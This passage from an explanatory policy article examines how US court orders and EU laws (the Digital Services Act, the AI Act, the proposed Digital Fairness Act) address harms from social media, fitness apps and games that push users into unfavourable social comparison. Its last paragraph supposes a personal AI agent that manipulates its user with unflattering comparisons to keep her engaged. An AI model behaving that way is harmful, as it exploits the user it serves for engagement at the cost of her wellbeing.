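Critics also argue that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify rules of this kind. The New Mexico judge relied partly on expert witness Zachary Ward's analysis of a 2023 student survey. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He estimated that these children made up 21% of those with a concern, which implies that nearly half of all children that age had one.

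These are large effects. If distress followed a bell curve, cutting the share of children with a concern by ten percentage points would require average distress to fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is roughly four times the improvement Allcott and colleagues found when adults left Facebook for five extra weeks. Both figures could be right, because teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults and Ward was estimating the effect of all social media. But Ward could adjust only for other influences that the survey recorded, which can miss unrecorded causes and the effect of unhappiness on social media use.

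Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including clinicians' experience and Meta's own documents. Courts have to decide cases without a perfect experiment, and Meta had ended Project Mercury, which might have supplied better evidence. But his conclusion concerned the combined effects of social media, including lost sleep and sexual exploitation, so it gives little support to any particular estimate of the harm from comparison.

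### Europe

The European Union regulates large platforms' systems more directly through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental wellbeing, including risks from the design of their recommendation systems. They must also offer every user, including adults, at least one way of ranking posts that doesn't rely on profiling. A platform could meet this requirement by ranking posts by overall popularity rather than by date, but that might favour the people with whom users compare themselves unfavourably.

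The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't mention social comparison, and it lets platforms choose how to reduce the risks they find. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, breached the Act. This is closer to an allegation than to a finding, because TikTok can respond before the Commission decides.

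The EU's AI Act, which covers software in general and not only social media, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans can apply even if the developer didn't intend the effect.

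A feed that learned to hold a 15-year-old girl's attention with pictures of very thin models might come under this ban, but a regulator would have to show that the feed exploited her age, distorted her behaviour and was likely to harm her significantly. A slight drop in mood probably wouldn't count as significant harm. An adult's low opinion of her body is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, although a severe eating disorder might count as a disability.

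The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission has considered using it to tackle addictive design and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. It isn't yet law, so companies have no duties under it.

### Fitness apps, games and personal AI agents

None of the American orders described here requires a fitness app or a game to change how it chooses comparison targets, so a running app can still rank a 15-year-old last among twenty faster runners every morning. The consent judgment covers Facebook and Instagram, and the New Mexico order does not even cover WhatsApp, another Meta service.

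General consumer law applies more widely than laws about social media. New Mexico's $375 million penalty came from a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A state could use such a law against, for example, a fitness company that presented invented rivals as real people, but it would be harder to use against a company that was open about an accurate but unflattering leaderboard.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act can apply to a fitness app or game that lets users share posts or scores publicly, but it exempts small companies from many duties and applies its strictest rules only to the largest platforms. Its rules for platforms usually would not cover a daily comparison that the app generates privately for one person. The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has no exception for private comparisons, and it covers an adaptive leaderboard if the manipulation and the likely harm are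 serious enough.

A personal AI agent, software that carries out tasks for a user, could compare her with others without a feed or a leaderboard, for example by telling her each evening that her friends had run further or earned more. The New Mexico order regulates Meta's AI chatbots only to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations with or about minors. The AI Act could apply to an agent that manipulated its user in a seriously harmful way. Otherwise, neither the Act nor the American orders stop an agent from learning which comparisons keep her talking.
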